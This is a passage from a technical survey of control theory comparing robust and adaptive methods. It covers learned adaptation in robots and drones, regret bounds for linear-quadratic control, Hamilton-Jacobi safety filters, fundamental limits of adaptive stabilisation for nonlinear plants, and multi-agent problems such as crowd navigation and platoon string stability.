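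With noisy actions, the correction raised the average score from −105 to 0 on an inverted pendulum, with almost no variation between runs. On the Half-Cheetah it raised the score from 1,920 to 2,516, but the standard deviation between runs was about 1,000. The theorem again bounds only the estimation error, and it assumes a known limit on the network's error. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that the correction cannot guarantee good performance by itself, because it brings the plant closer to the learned model, and the policy may perform poorly on that model.

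### Networks that learn to adapt

In all these designs, an engineer derives the adaptation rule, but a neural network can also learn to recognise what has changed. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), trained a four-legged robot this way in two stages, both in simulation. In the first stage, a small network took 17 quantities that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as friction, payload and motor strength, and compressed them into eight numbers. The policy received these numbers along with the robot's state. In the second stage, another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. For example, if a leg moves less than expected from its motor command, the robot may be carrying a load.

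On the real robot, a 12-kilogram Unitree A1, the estimator ran 10 times a second and the policy 100 times. The weights of both networks stayed fixed, and only the eight numbers changed, much like the adjustable gains of an adaptive controller. As in MRAC, these numbers did not have to be correct as long as they led to the right action. The robot never failed in trials on sand, mud and tall grass. It succeeded in 70% of trials down steps on a hiking trail and 80% of trials across piles of cement and pebbles, although its training had included no stairs or sinking ground. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of data from each new setting, and a robot that cannot yet walk may fall and break while collecting it. RMA has no stability proof, and Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover the range of situations the robot will meet.

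*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) keeps more of classical adaptive control. From 12 minutes of flight data, a network learned a set of functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on that can describe the aerodynamic force on a drone in different winds:

force ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

In flight, the functions stay fixed and an adaptation law updates only the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on, which amounts to adapting the last layer of the network. Because the unknown coefficients enter linearly, a Lyapunov proof is possible, and the paper states exponential stability. The proof covers the control loop in flight, not the training of the network. Any part of the real force that the learned functions cannot describe acts as a disturbance. In wind tunnel tests at up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone tracked its path with substantially smaller errors than with the best nonlinear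 and adaptive controllers of the time.

More recently, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) extended learned adaptation to a wider range of machines in *RAPTOR*. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate policy for each with RL, and then trained a single network to imitate all the policies. The network has only 2,084 parameters. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms without retraining, and it adjusted to each within milliseconds.

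*Generalist AI Control* (2026) tests one learned controller on seven plants, including a model of a Boeing 747, and compares it with LQI, a standard linear-quadratic design that needs a model of each plant. Both eliminated the steady error on all seven. On five of them, the learned controller took longer to settle, but its advantage is that the same controller works on different plants. It also ran on a real Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, without fine-tuning.

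The policy's own weights can also change in flight. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) uses a differentiable simulator to calculate directly how each weight affects the flight path. Two or three policy updates were enough to compensate when an added load raised a real quadrotor's mass from 190 to 260 grams and a wind blew across it. Such updates bring back some of the danger of learning on hardware. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) lists safety and the scarcity of data as the two main challenges.

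### Meta-learning with a Lyapunov function

Cao, Shen and Quan (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, try to combine fast adaptation with a proof of stability. Their method, Reptile-D-learning, trains three networks together. The first represents a Lyapunov function V, the second estimates how fast V changes for a given state and action, and the third is the policy, which learns to choose actions that make V fall.

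The starting weights come from Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm. Reptile samples several plants with different constants, such as mass and friction, and trains a copy of the starting weights on each for a few steps. It then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the average of the trained copies. After many repetitions, the starting weights need only a little further training to suit a new plant of the same kind.

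Cao and colleagues compared this with ordinary D-learning, which trains the same three networks without Reptile. On three variants of a simulated pendulum, the new method brought the pendulum to rest in 58, 106 and 49 steps, compared with 115, 176 and 119 for ordinary D-learning. When the pendulum's mass was 3.0, above the training range of 0.5 to 2.0, the new method reached stable performance after five rounds of adaptation, which ordinary D-learning had not matched after 20. On a simulated quadrotor with 1.5 times the normal mass and inertia, the new method took ten rounds to reach a level that ordinary D-learning reached in about 50.

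The stability result assumes that V falls at a rate of at least η|x|² on the average training plant, and that the new plant's different dynamics raise V's rate of change by at most c|x|², where c is smaller than η. V then still falls at a rate of at least (η − c)|x|² on the new plant, so the starting policy is stable even before it adapts. The result doesn't show that training finds such a V, because training penalises violations only at sampled states. The result also doesn't cover the period when the weights are changing. Cao and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

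### Regret in linear-quadratic control

Researchers understand the cost of adaptation best for linear plants with a quadratic cost. Let the plant be

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

where w is random noise and the controller is not given the matrices A and B. Let J* be the lowest average cost per step that a controller with full knowledge of A and B could achieve. The regret after T steps is the total extra cost:

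Regret(T) = Σ [ cost(t) − J* ]

If a controller never reaches the optimum, its regret grows in proportion to T. The best possible rate is √T, apart from logarithmic factors. At this rate, a run 100 times longer has ten times the regret, so the average regret per step falls to a tenth.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the controller adds an exploratory signal of energy ε² to each action. Over T steps, this adds about ε²T to the total cost. The resulting data reduce the squared error in the estimates of A and B to about 1/(ε²T). Near the optimum, the extra cost per step is proportional to this squared error, so inaccurate gains add about 1/ε² over the whole run. The sum ε²T + 1/ε² is smallest when ε² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

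Fisher and Annaswamy (2026) describe in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* how researchers arrived at this rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved the first √T bound in 2011, but their algorithm repeatedly solves an optimisation problem that may be too slow for real-time control. In 2018, Dean and colleagues proved a bound of T^(2/3) for a method that estimates A and B and then computes gains as if the estimates were exact. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Mania and colleagues improved the bound for this kind of method to √T in 2019, and in 2020 Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm has a better dependence on T.

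These rates describe long runs and leave out a constant factor, which can be enormous if the loop starts unstable. In the first section's plant with a = 1.8, the rule u = −0.3x makes the offset grow by 50% per step. Without disturbances, an offset of 0.1 metres passes the kerb at one metre after six steps and reaches 332 metres after 20. A regret bound can include this growth in its constant, but a real vehicle would have crashed. Many earlier algorithms avoid the problem by assuming the engineer already has a stabilising controller. Others rely on exploration to make the loop stable, so they may apply an unstable controller until they have learned enough.

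Fisher and Annaswamy's algorithm, MRAC-LQR, handles stability and optimality in separate loops. A fast inner loop uses direct adaptation to make the plant follow a stable reference model. A slow outer loop adds sine waves to the actions, estimates A and B, and replaces the reference model with one that would be optimal for those estimates. The outer loop makes this replacement only after it has gathered enough new information and the previous reference model has been in place long enough. The sine waves weaken over time. Fisher and Annaswamy prefer them to random noise because an engineer can keep them at low frequencies, away from the fast unmodelled dynamics that destabilised Rohrs's loop.

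The inner loop is stable without exploration, so an operator can switch off the sine waves at any time, even at the start. With exploration, the regret grows as √T with high probability, apart from logarithmic factors. In 1,000 simulated trials on a slightly unstable plant, MRAC-LQR performed as well as the standard method when both began with a stabilising controller. When the initial controller was unstable, MRAC-LQR stabilised the plant quickly, while the other methods did so only after large initial costs.

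The designer must know a stable reference model that the plant can match, and bounds on the unknown parameters. The proof also assumes a linear plant with constant A and B, and a controller that measures the whole state. The method makes large excursions unlikely but sets no hard limit on them, so the vehicle would still need a separate safeguard to keep it off the kerb.

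## Why are strongly nonlinear dynamics hard for both?

The regret bounds for adaptive control and much of the robust theory described so far assume a linear plant, but real machines are often nonlinear. For example, air drag grows roughly with the square of speed, and the ground pushes on a robot's foot only while they touch.

Robust control can also handle nonlinear models, though. The small-gain theorem allows nonlinear errors, and barrier functions allow nonlinear dynamics. Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) reachability defines the largest set of states in which any controller can keep a nonlinear plant safe, but its main difficulty is the amount of computation it needs. The difficulty for adaptive control is that a nonlinear plant can diverge faster than any controller can learn about it.

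### The largest robustly safe set

Let the next state be f(x, u, d), where u is the action and d is a disturbance from a bounded set. Let m(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative once the plant has failed. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur after a start at x, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. It satisfies the Isaacs equation:

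V(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The first term is the current safety margin, and the second is the best value the controller can guarantee from the next step on. Because the equation takes the minimum of the two, the value depends only on the smallest margin along the trajectory, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards, so good steps can make up for a bad one. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal robust safe set. From any state outside it, the worst disturbances cause a safety violation whatever the controller does.

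The robot approaching a wall in the section on robust RL shows what this adds. Its distance from the limit is h, its speed is v, a push can add 0.5 m/s towards the wall, and the motor can change the speed by 1.2 m/s each second. In the worst case, the robot stops approaching only when it reverses at 0.5 m/s, by which time it has come (v + 0.5)²/2.4 metres closer. For speeds above −0.5 m/s, the value is therefore

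V = h − (v + 0.5)²/2.4

At h = 2 m, the robot may drive at up to 1.69 m/s, so it may drive at 1.5 m/s, the speed at which the earlier filter had no solution. At h = 5 m, the maximum is 2.96 m/s, but the earlier barrier condition would have allowed 4.5 m/s, which is too fast to stop in time. The value function avoids both errors because it accounts for the brakes' limits.

A nonlinear example comes from Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*. A motor must keep a pendulum within 60 degrees of upright while a disturbance pushes it. The angular acceleration is

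10 sin θ + u/2 + (F/2) cos θ

where θ is the angle from upright, the motor's action u lies between −20 and 20, and the disturbance F lies between −2 and 2. At the upright position, the motor can overcome gravity and the worst disturbance with 9 units of acceleration to spare. At 60 degrees only 0.84 units remain.

An energy calculation shows that the motor can still recover the pendulum if it passes the upright position at up to 3.03 radians per second. Oh and colleagues compare the maximal set with a robust barrier function that an engineer could derive by hand, which is valid but allows only 0.98 radians per second at the same position. Much of the conservatism of robust control therefore comes from the choice of certificate, and using the exact value function could avoid it.

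### A trillion cells for six dimensions

To solve the Isaacs equation numerically, a computer divides the state space into a grid, starts with V = m in every cell, and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. With 100 grid points per dimension, the number of cells grows as follows:

| Plant | State dimensions | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10⁴ |
| Rigid body moving in a plane | 6 | 10¹² |
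| Quadrotor | 13 | 10²⁶ |
| Four-legged robot | 36 | 10⁷² |

At eight bytes per cell, the six-dimensional grid takes up eight terabytes. A coarser grid allows only a few more dimensions, since the quadrotor still needs 10¹³ cells at ten points per dimension.

Linear plants largely avoid this growth. In the linear-quadratic H-infinity game, the value function is quadratic, and a quadratic function of 36 variables has only 666 coefficients for its squares and products. A nonlinear plant's value function can have almost any shape, with sharp edges where the best manoeuvre changes from, say, braking to swerving, so there is generally no short formula to fit.

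### Learning the value function

Researchers therefore approximate V with neural networks. Oh and colleagues use adversarial RL to learn a function of state, action and disturbance:

Q(x, u, d) = min{ m(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

A learning algorithm can estimate Q from simulated steps, so the designer needs a simulator but not the system's equations. One network represents Q, a second outputs the controller's action, and a third takes that action as input and outputs the disturbance. The disturbance network learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to the best response to the controller's current policy. Zhang and colleagues used a similar update schedule for linear plants.

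The result serves as a safety filter. At each step, among the actions that keep Q above a chosen fraction of V(x) under the worst disturbance, the filter looks for the one closest to the task policy's choice. With the exact V and Q, such an action always exists inside the maximal safe set, because the best safe action preserves all of V. Finding the worst disturbance for every candidate action would take too long, so another network predicts it. Oh and colleagues trained this network against controllers saved from several training runs, since the filter may choose actions that the final controller never would.

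On the pendulum, the learned safe set nearly matched the maximal one computed on a grid. The second test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. A learned opponent could push the robot's torso at any point and in any direction with up to 50 newtons of force. A trial counted as a failure if a monitored corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground.

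| Controller | Safe trials out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Task policy without a filter | 16% |
| Filter that switches to a learned fallback at the last moment | 38% |
| Filter based on Q | 100% |

The switching filter intervenes only when the task policy's action would leave the learned safe set, so a small error in V can make it act too late. It also switched so often that the robot made little progress. The filter based on Q intervenes earlier and more gently. Fifty independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%, but only against this opponent.

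### What the approximation no longer proves

The theorem behind the filter applies to the exact solution of the Isaacs equation. For the learned version, Oh and colleagues prove only a local result. If the disturbance network is at least as damaging as every slightly different version of itself, then an action that passes the filter's test against that network also passes against those versions. A very different disturbance could still be worse, and the test relies on the learned Q.

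Training also changes the equation. To make repeated updates converge, RL methods usually solve a discounted version:

V(x) = (1 − γ) m(x) + γ min{ m(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Suppose the margin is 1 now, but the best value the controller can guarantee from the next step is −0.05. The plant will fail, so the true value is −0.05. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055, which marks the state as safe. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this error. This is why *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) warns that training with a discounted loss does not certify safety.

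The errors can be very large. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, tested several methods on a simulated 13-dimensional quadrotor that had to fly through a gate. One was ISAACS, an adversarial RL method that Oh and colleagues' training also builds on. It marked 67.67% of all states as safe, but its own policy failed to keep the quadrotor safe when starting from any of the sampled states. Most of the sampled states were unsafe under any policy, because gravity was bound to push the quadrotor past its vertical speed limit.

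Feng and colleagues' method learns backwards in time. It learns the values for the last moments of the manoeuvre, freezes them, and uses them as targets for the moments before. They assume that the action and the disturbance enter the dynamics linearly, so the best choice for each is usually its upper or lower limit. The method can then compare these limits directly instead of training two opponents against each other. It marked 3.73% of states as safe, and a statistical test confirmed a set covering 3.65%, but the test did not confirm any safe set for ISAACS.

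The method also worked on an 80-dimensional problem with a known exact solution, where it wrongly marked about 2% of unsafe states as safe. On a physical model car, a filter based on the method prevented collisions for ten laps, whereas the unfiltered controller crashed three times in its first lap.

The statistical test uses conformal prediction, which calibrates an error bound on sampled states. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), the test shrinks the learned safe set until, with high confidence, at most a chosen share of its states is unsafe. Feng and colleagues set this share at 1%. The guarantee applies to randomly drawn states, but a plant in operation does not visit states at random. A task policy that keeps pushing towards the boundary may reach the unsafe 1% far more often than random sampling would.

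A hard guarantee requires formal verification. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a solver to search the whole domain for a state that the network marks as safe but that is unsafe or leads out of the marked set. If no such state exists, the certificate is proved. The search is NP-hard, so they first train the network on regions where violations are likely, to reduce the solver's work.

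Their proof covers one fixed backup controller and a neural network model of how the plant behaves under it. The filter's guarantee does not account for disturbances and assumes that this model matches the real dynamics exactly throughout the certified set. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead proves a bound, over the whole domain, on how far its neural network can be from satisfying the underlying equation. The bound gives one set guaranteed to lie inside the true reachable set and another guaranteed to contain it. This also takes heavy computation. So far, the methods that reach dozens of dimensions give statistical evidence, and the exhaustive proofs depend on a known or learned model.

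### Adaptive control of nonlinear plants

An adaptive controller avoids computing the worst case over the whole state space, but classical update rules require the unknown constants to enter the dynamics linearly. The friction force θ₁v + θ₂v|v| meets this condition because each constant multiplies a known function of the speed v. A force such as sin(θx) does not meet it, and at x = 1 the values θ = 0.5 and θ ≈ 2.64 produce the same force, so an update rule that reduces the error may settle on the wrong value.

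The matching condition is a second restriction, which backstepping relaxes for plants whose equations form a chain, for example:

dx₁/dt = θx₁² + x₂  and  dx₂/dt = u

The unknown term is in the first equation and the action in the second, so the matching condition does not hold. The engineer first treats x₂ as if it were the action. With an estimate θ̂ of θ, the ideal value of x₂ would be α = −x₁ − θ̂x₁², which would cancel the estimated nonlinearity and bring x₁ back to zero. The real action then drives the difference z = x₂ − α to zero. The Lyapunov function contains both errors and the error of the estimate:

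E = ½x₁² + ½z² + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

Here γ is the adaptation rate. The unknown terms in dE/dt cancel if the estimate follows

dθ̂/dt = γx₁² [ x₁ + (1 + 2θ̂x₁) z ]

and the action is

u = −z − x₁ − (1 + 2θ̂x₁)(θ̂x₁² + x₂) − x₁² dθ̂/dt

This leaves dE/dt = −x₁² − z², so both errors tend to zero from any starting point. A longer chain needs one such step for each equation.

The proof assumes an actuator without limits. With γ = 1, θ̂ = 1 and x₂ exactly at its ideal value, the action is 1 at x₁ = 1 but −99,800 at x₁ = 10, a range no real motor has.

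In contraction methods, which do not need a chain, the engineer looks for a distance measure under which all neighbouring trajectories of the closed loop approach each other at some minimum rate. For dx/dt = −x − x³, a small gap δ between two trajectories changes at the rate −(1 + 3x²)δ, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) everywhere. Once such a measure is found, the controller can follow any trajectory the plant can produce, without a new proof for each one. The adaptive contraction design described earlier used this to handle unknown constants in equations that the action does not enter directly. However, the condition must hold at every state, so finding a suitable measure is harder in higher dimensions.

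### Why a neural network does not remove the need for a model

If the form of the nonlinearity is unknown, an engineer can approximate it with a neural network and adapt the weights. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, point out that this approach is circular. The theorems about network accuracy apply only on a bounded region. To know that the state stays in that region, the engineer must first prove stability, and the network is of little help with that proof.

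Suppose a network has learned the force x³ from data with |x| ≤ 1. Many networks continue roughly in a straight line beyond their data, so at x = 3 such a network would predict a force of about 7, while the real force is 27. A controller that cancels the predicted force leaves about 20 of the real force uncancelled, which pushes the state further from the data. Xie and Guo add that finding the best weights is a difficult optimisation problem and that some approximation error always remains.

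Another controller can keep the state in the region, but designing it requires a bound on the unknown force. Xie and Guo instead asked how much uncertainty any feedback can handle. Their definition of feedback covers every rule that computes the action from past and present measurements, so it includes RL policies with memory.

### Growth that outruns learning

The simplest case has one unknown constant θ and a known function f:

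y(t+1) = θ f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

Here y is the measured output, w is noise, and f grows like |y|^b for large y. With b = 1, this is essentially the one-step plant from the first section. Guo first proved, for Gaussian noise, that some controller can stabilise the plant from every starting point if b is below 4, and that none can if b is 4 or more. He surveys this result in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*. Li and Xie prove the same limit for bounded noise in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, and their argument is short enough to give here.

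Without noise, there would be no limit, since one measurement would reveal θ exactly. With noise of up to w̄, a step that starts from y(t−1) determines θ to within about w̄/|y(t−1)|^b. A large output therefore gives a precise estimate. At the next step, the plant multiplies the remaining error by |y(t)|^b. If the output keeps growing, then up to constant factors,

|y(t+1)| ≈ w̄ ( |y(t)| / |y(t−1)| )^b

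Taking logarithms and dropping the constant gives

log|y(t+1)| ≈ b ( log|y(t)| − log|y(t−1)| )

To see how this behaves, try log|y(t)| = r^t. Then r² − br + b = 0, so

r = ( b ± √(b² − 4b) ) / 2

When b is below 4, the number under the square root is negative. The solutions then oscillate, so growth has to end. When b is 4 or more, the roots are real and greater than 1, and growth can continue forever. At b = 4 the root is 2, so the logarithm doubles at every step.

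Starting from outputs of 10 and then 100, the formula gives these values of log₁₀|y|:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| b = 3.9 | 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| b = 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

With b = 3.9, the output peaks near 10¹³⁷ at the ninth step before eventually coming back down. Stability in this theorem means only that the output stays finite, which isn't enough to keep a real machine safe.

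No controller can avoid this limit. After each measurement, an interval of values of θ still fits the data, and its width is at least w̄/|y(t−1)|^b. The best action cancels the midpoint of the possible outcomes. Even then, for every θ in the quarter of the interval at either end, the remaining error is at least a quarter of the interval's width times |y(t)|^b. At every step, Li and Xie choose one of these quarters and, within it, a smaller interval that still fits the next measurement. These intervals are nested, so at least one value of θ belongs to all of them. If b ≥ 4 and the starting output is large enough, the output grows forever for that θ and a suitable sequence of noise.

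The limit is lower when more of the system is unknown. In *A New Critical Case for Adaptive Nonlinear Stabilization*, Li and Guo also treat the actuator's strength as unknown. This raises the exponent in the growth formula from b to b + 1, so stabilisation is possible only for b below 3.

Li, Xie and Guo, in *Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, consider several powers of y, each with its own unknown constant. For the two terms θ₁y^b₁ + θ₂y^b₂, where b₁ is greater than both b₂ and 1, stabilisation is possible exactly when

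x³ − b₁x² + (b₁ − b₂)x + b₂ > 0 for every x from 1 to b₁

The condition holds for powers 2 and 1 but fails for 3 and 2, because the expression is negative between 1.62 and 2. A system with either term alone could be stabilised, since both powers are below 4. Guo notes that with enough unknown constants, stabilisation is impossible in general once the highest power exceeds 1. A model with many adjustable weights therefore needs another restriction, such as a limit on how fast its output can grow.

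### When the whole function is unknown

Xie and Guo also studied plants whose nonlinearity is completely unknown:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

They measure the uncertainty by a generalised Lipschitz constant L, which is the limit, as α grows without bound, of

the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / (|x − y| + α)

L is the steepest average slope of f over long distances. Bounded jumps and wiggles do not affect it, so adding a step of height 10 to f(x) = 3x leaves L at 3. The controller knows only an upper limit on L. Xie and Guo prove that some controller can stabilise every such plant exactly when this limit is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91.

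The number comes from another race between growth and learning. Let R(t) be the width of the range that contains all outputs so far, and ignore the noise. If the latest output widened the range, it lies R(t) − R(t−1) from the nearest earlier output. The controller has seen the effect of f at that earlier point, so its prediction of f at the new point can be wrong by up to L times this distance. The safest target is the middle of the range. In the worst case, the new width is then

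R(t+1) = ½R(t) + L ( R(t) − R(t−1) )

Substituting R(t) = r^t gives r² − (L + ½)r + L = 0. For L below about 0.09, the roots are real but less than 1, so the range does not grow. For L between about 0.09 and 2.91, the roots are complex, so the widening stops. For L of at least 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91), the roots are real and greater than 1, so the range can widen without end. With L = 2 and initial widths of 1 and 2, the range widens to 3 and then 3.5, after which the next output falls inside it. With L = 3 and the same initial widths, the range keeps doubling, to 4, 8 and so on.

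The limit depends heavily on what is known about the form of f. If f were known to be a straight line through zero, the controller could stabilise the plant for any slope, because one informative measurement would give information about f everywhere. With no knowledge of the form, a measurement is useful only for nearby outputs. Partial knowledge also helps, because if f(x) determines f(−x), the controller can aim at zero and the limit rises to 4.

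### What the limits depend on

Both limits apply in discrete time, where the controller must wait a whole step before it can react. In continuous time, a controller can keep the state of dx/dt = θx^b + u bounded for every b without learning θ. It applies the action u = −sign(x)|x|^(b+1), which is stronger than the unknown term whenever |x| exceeds |θ| and so pushes the state back toward zero. This method, called nonlinear damping, fails in discrete time because the controller holds such a strong action for a whole step and the state overshoots.

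Digital controllers lie between the two cases because they act on a continuous plant at fixed intervals. Guo reports limits for unknown functions whose size is at most L|x| plus a constant. If the controller samples every h seconds, stabilisation is possible when Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, and impossible when Lh exceeds 7.53. For L = 10 per second, a sampling interval under 0.139 seconds is short enough and one over 0.753 seconds is too long. Guo leaves the range between these values open. Faster sampling can solve part of the problem if the sensors and actuators are fast enough.

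The limits also concern global stabilisation, which means recovery from every starting point. If b = 4, the engineer knows θ to within ±1, and the noise is at most 0.1, Li and Xie's conditions for unstoppable growth hold for any starting output above about 18. These conditions do not imply that a plant starting at 0.5 must fail. Many machines operate only in a limited range, so a guarantee for that range may be enough.

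### Stabilising a plant within a region

Global stabilisation is often impossible because actuators have limits. *A Framework for Adaptive Stabilisation of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Siriya, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires only that the plant stay in a region where control works. In its model of the plant, unknown constants multiply known functions of state and action. At each step, the controller estimates the constants by least squares, acts as if the estimates were correct, and adds a little random exploration.

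The proof again depends on whether the estimates become accurate before the state leaves the region, but here the controller can succeed. If the estimates are accurate enough, the controller keeps the state in the region despite the noise. While the state is there, the noise makes the data informative enough for the estimates to improve. Siriya and colleagues calculate one time by which the estimates will probably be good enough, and another before which the state will probably not have left the region. If the first time is earlier, which an engineer can check before the run, then with a chosen probability the state stays in the region forever and the estimation error tends to zero.

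Their example is a plant whose actuator works only while |x| is at most 3,000:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t) + w(t)

The controller is not given the coefficients 1 and 0.1. The action is at most 1 in size and the noise at most 0.07, so the state can move by at most 0.17 per step. Starting at 0.5, the state would take more than 17,000 steps to leave the region, so the controller has a long time to learn. The plant behaved stably in 100 simulated trials.

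The assumptions exclude many harder plants. They require the known functions to grow at most polynomially, and the state to grow more slowly than exponentially when actions and noise are bounded. The lane-keeping plant with a = 1.8 fails the second requirement because its offset grows by 80% per step without control. The analysis is also conservative. In the example, the calculated learning time was far longer than the simulated plant took to settle, so the proof may require a much larger region than the method needs in practice.

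## Why do several learning agents make both harder?

All the plants so far had a single controller. Suppose that the lane-keeping vehicle has two, perhaps because two suppliers each added a steering aid:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t) + w(t)

Suppose a = 1.4 and each controller applies the robust rule from the first section, u = −1.4x, which is safe for every a between 1.0 and 1.8. Either controller alone cancels the term a x and keeps the vehicle within 0.1 metres of the middle of its lane. Together they multiply the offset by 1.4 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.4 at each step. The vehicle swings from side to side, 40% further each time, and an offset of 0.1 metres passes the kerb on the seventh step even without a disturbance.

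Both safety proofs are correct, but neither covers this case. While controller 2 runs, controller 1 acts on a plant whose effective coefficient is 1.4 − 1.4 = 0, outside the range from 1.0 to 1.8. Controller 1's designer therefore needs some model of controller 2. The designer can treat another agent as a disturbance within a stated bound, a set of unknown parameters to estimate, or a player with its own aims.

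### Other agents as disturbances

Controller 2 may apply an action of up to 1.4 anywhere in the safe set. If the designer of controller 1 treats this action as part of the disturbance, the bound on w rises from 0.1 to 1.5. No controller can then guarantee |x| ≤ 1, because one disturbance can push the vehicle from the middle of the lane past the kerb.

A robot in a crowd has the same difficulty. Suppose its planner assumes only that people walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. After one second, a person could be anywhere in a circle of radius 1.5 metres around their starting point, and after three seconds the radius is 4.5 metres. If one person starts in the middle of a hall nine metres wide, the planner must therefore treat the whole width as blocked after three seconds. In the tube controller of the second section, feedback kept correcting the error, so the tube never extended more than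 0.2 on either side. The robot cannot control pedestrians in this way, so the circles keep growing until they cover every path forward.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem, in which the planner classifies every path as unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Stopping does not satisfy the constraint either, because a pedestrian who may walk anywhere may walk into a stationary robot. Detours can be worse than stopping. In one run in a Caltech dining hall, a robot hit the wall while making way for people.

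A shorter planning horizon makes the circles smaller, but the robot must then drive slowly enough to stop within that horizon. Another response is to predict each person's path more precisely, but Trautman argues that this works only in sparse crowds. Even with exact predictions, the planner would have to fit the robot into the space left over, which shrinks as people are added. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor in such a plan, although in reality they would step aside.

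The mistake is to treat people's paths as independent of the robot's. Assuming that everyone will give way is also unsafe, because the robot would then drive at people who have not seen it. Trautman instead predicts the robot's and people's paths together, with the robot and the people making room for each other.

### Disturbances that grow along a line

Treating other agents as disturbances can fail even if every agent moves very little at first. In a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow each other closely, each vehicle's controller treats the movement of the vehicle ahead as a disturbance. Let p be a vehicle's deviation from its assigned place in the line and v the rate at which p changes. Suppose that vehicle i accelerates at

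(p_{i−1} − p_i) + 2(v_{i−1} − v_i)

Any single follower is stable, because its error dies away exponentially once the vehicle ahead drives steadily. If the vehicle ahead instead sways back and forth at a frequency of ω radians per second, the follower sways at the same frequency, with its amplitude multiplied by

√(1 + 4ω²) / (1 + ω²)

This factor is above 1 for every frequency below √2. Its largest value is 1.155, at ω = 0.71. A sway of one metre at that frequency grows to 4.2 metres after ten followers and to almost 18 metres after twenty.

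*String stable integral control design for vehicle platoons with disturbances* (2020) defines a platoon as string stable if disturbances shrink along the line of vehicles, regardless of its length. The formal definition in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) requires error limits that do not depend on the number of vehicles, so vehicles can join or leave without affecting stability.

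Better gains would not fix the example, because a line with a gain of k on the distance amplifies every frequency below √(2k), whatever the gain on the speed. Wu, Zhang and Dimarogonas (2022), in *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges*, recall the general theorem that every linear controller is string unstable if it sets its vehicle's acceleration, keeps a constant distance and measures only the distances between vehicles. A robust controller must therefore tolerate any bounded movement ahead and also pass on no more movement than it receives.

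Relaxing the conditions can restore string stability. Under a time-headway policy, the desired gap grows with speed. In the example, adding 0.45 seconds of travel to each gap removes the amplification at every frequency, but at 30 m/s this makes each gap 13.5 metres longer. Weaker gains need more room: if both gains are 0.2, the required headway is 2.3 seconds. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, give an example with these gains, a headway of 1.5 seconds and a small sensor delay, and it is string unstable. They also found all seven commercial systems they tested to be string unstable, and in a line of eight cars a speed change of 6 mph grew to 25 mph. (Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. The name does not imply adaptive control in the sense used here.)

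The other solution is for vehicles to communicate. Wu and colleagues note that a platoon with constant distances can be string stable if the leader broadcasts its motion to every vehicle, but limited range and delays make this impractical for long platoons. They designed a nonlinear controller for vehicles that each receive data from r vehicles ahead, and proved an upper bound on the largest spacing error. With n followers, the effect of disturbances on this bound grows as the square root of n/r, where n/r is first rounded up to a whole number. For 20 followers, the square root is about 4.5 if each receives data only from the vehicle directly ahead, and 2 if each receives data from five. Their analysis leaves out communication delays, which a longer range can cause.

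### Other agents as unknown parameters

An adaptive controller does not need a bound on what the other agent may do, because it can estimate the other agent's effect from data. In the vehicle example, both steering controllers are now adaptive and there are no disturbances. Controller 1 applies u₁ = −k₁x to a plant whose effective coefficient is 1.4 − k₂. It calculates this coefficient exactly from one step of data, then sets k₁ equal to it. Controller 2 does the same with 1.4 − k₁ and sets k₂ to the result.

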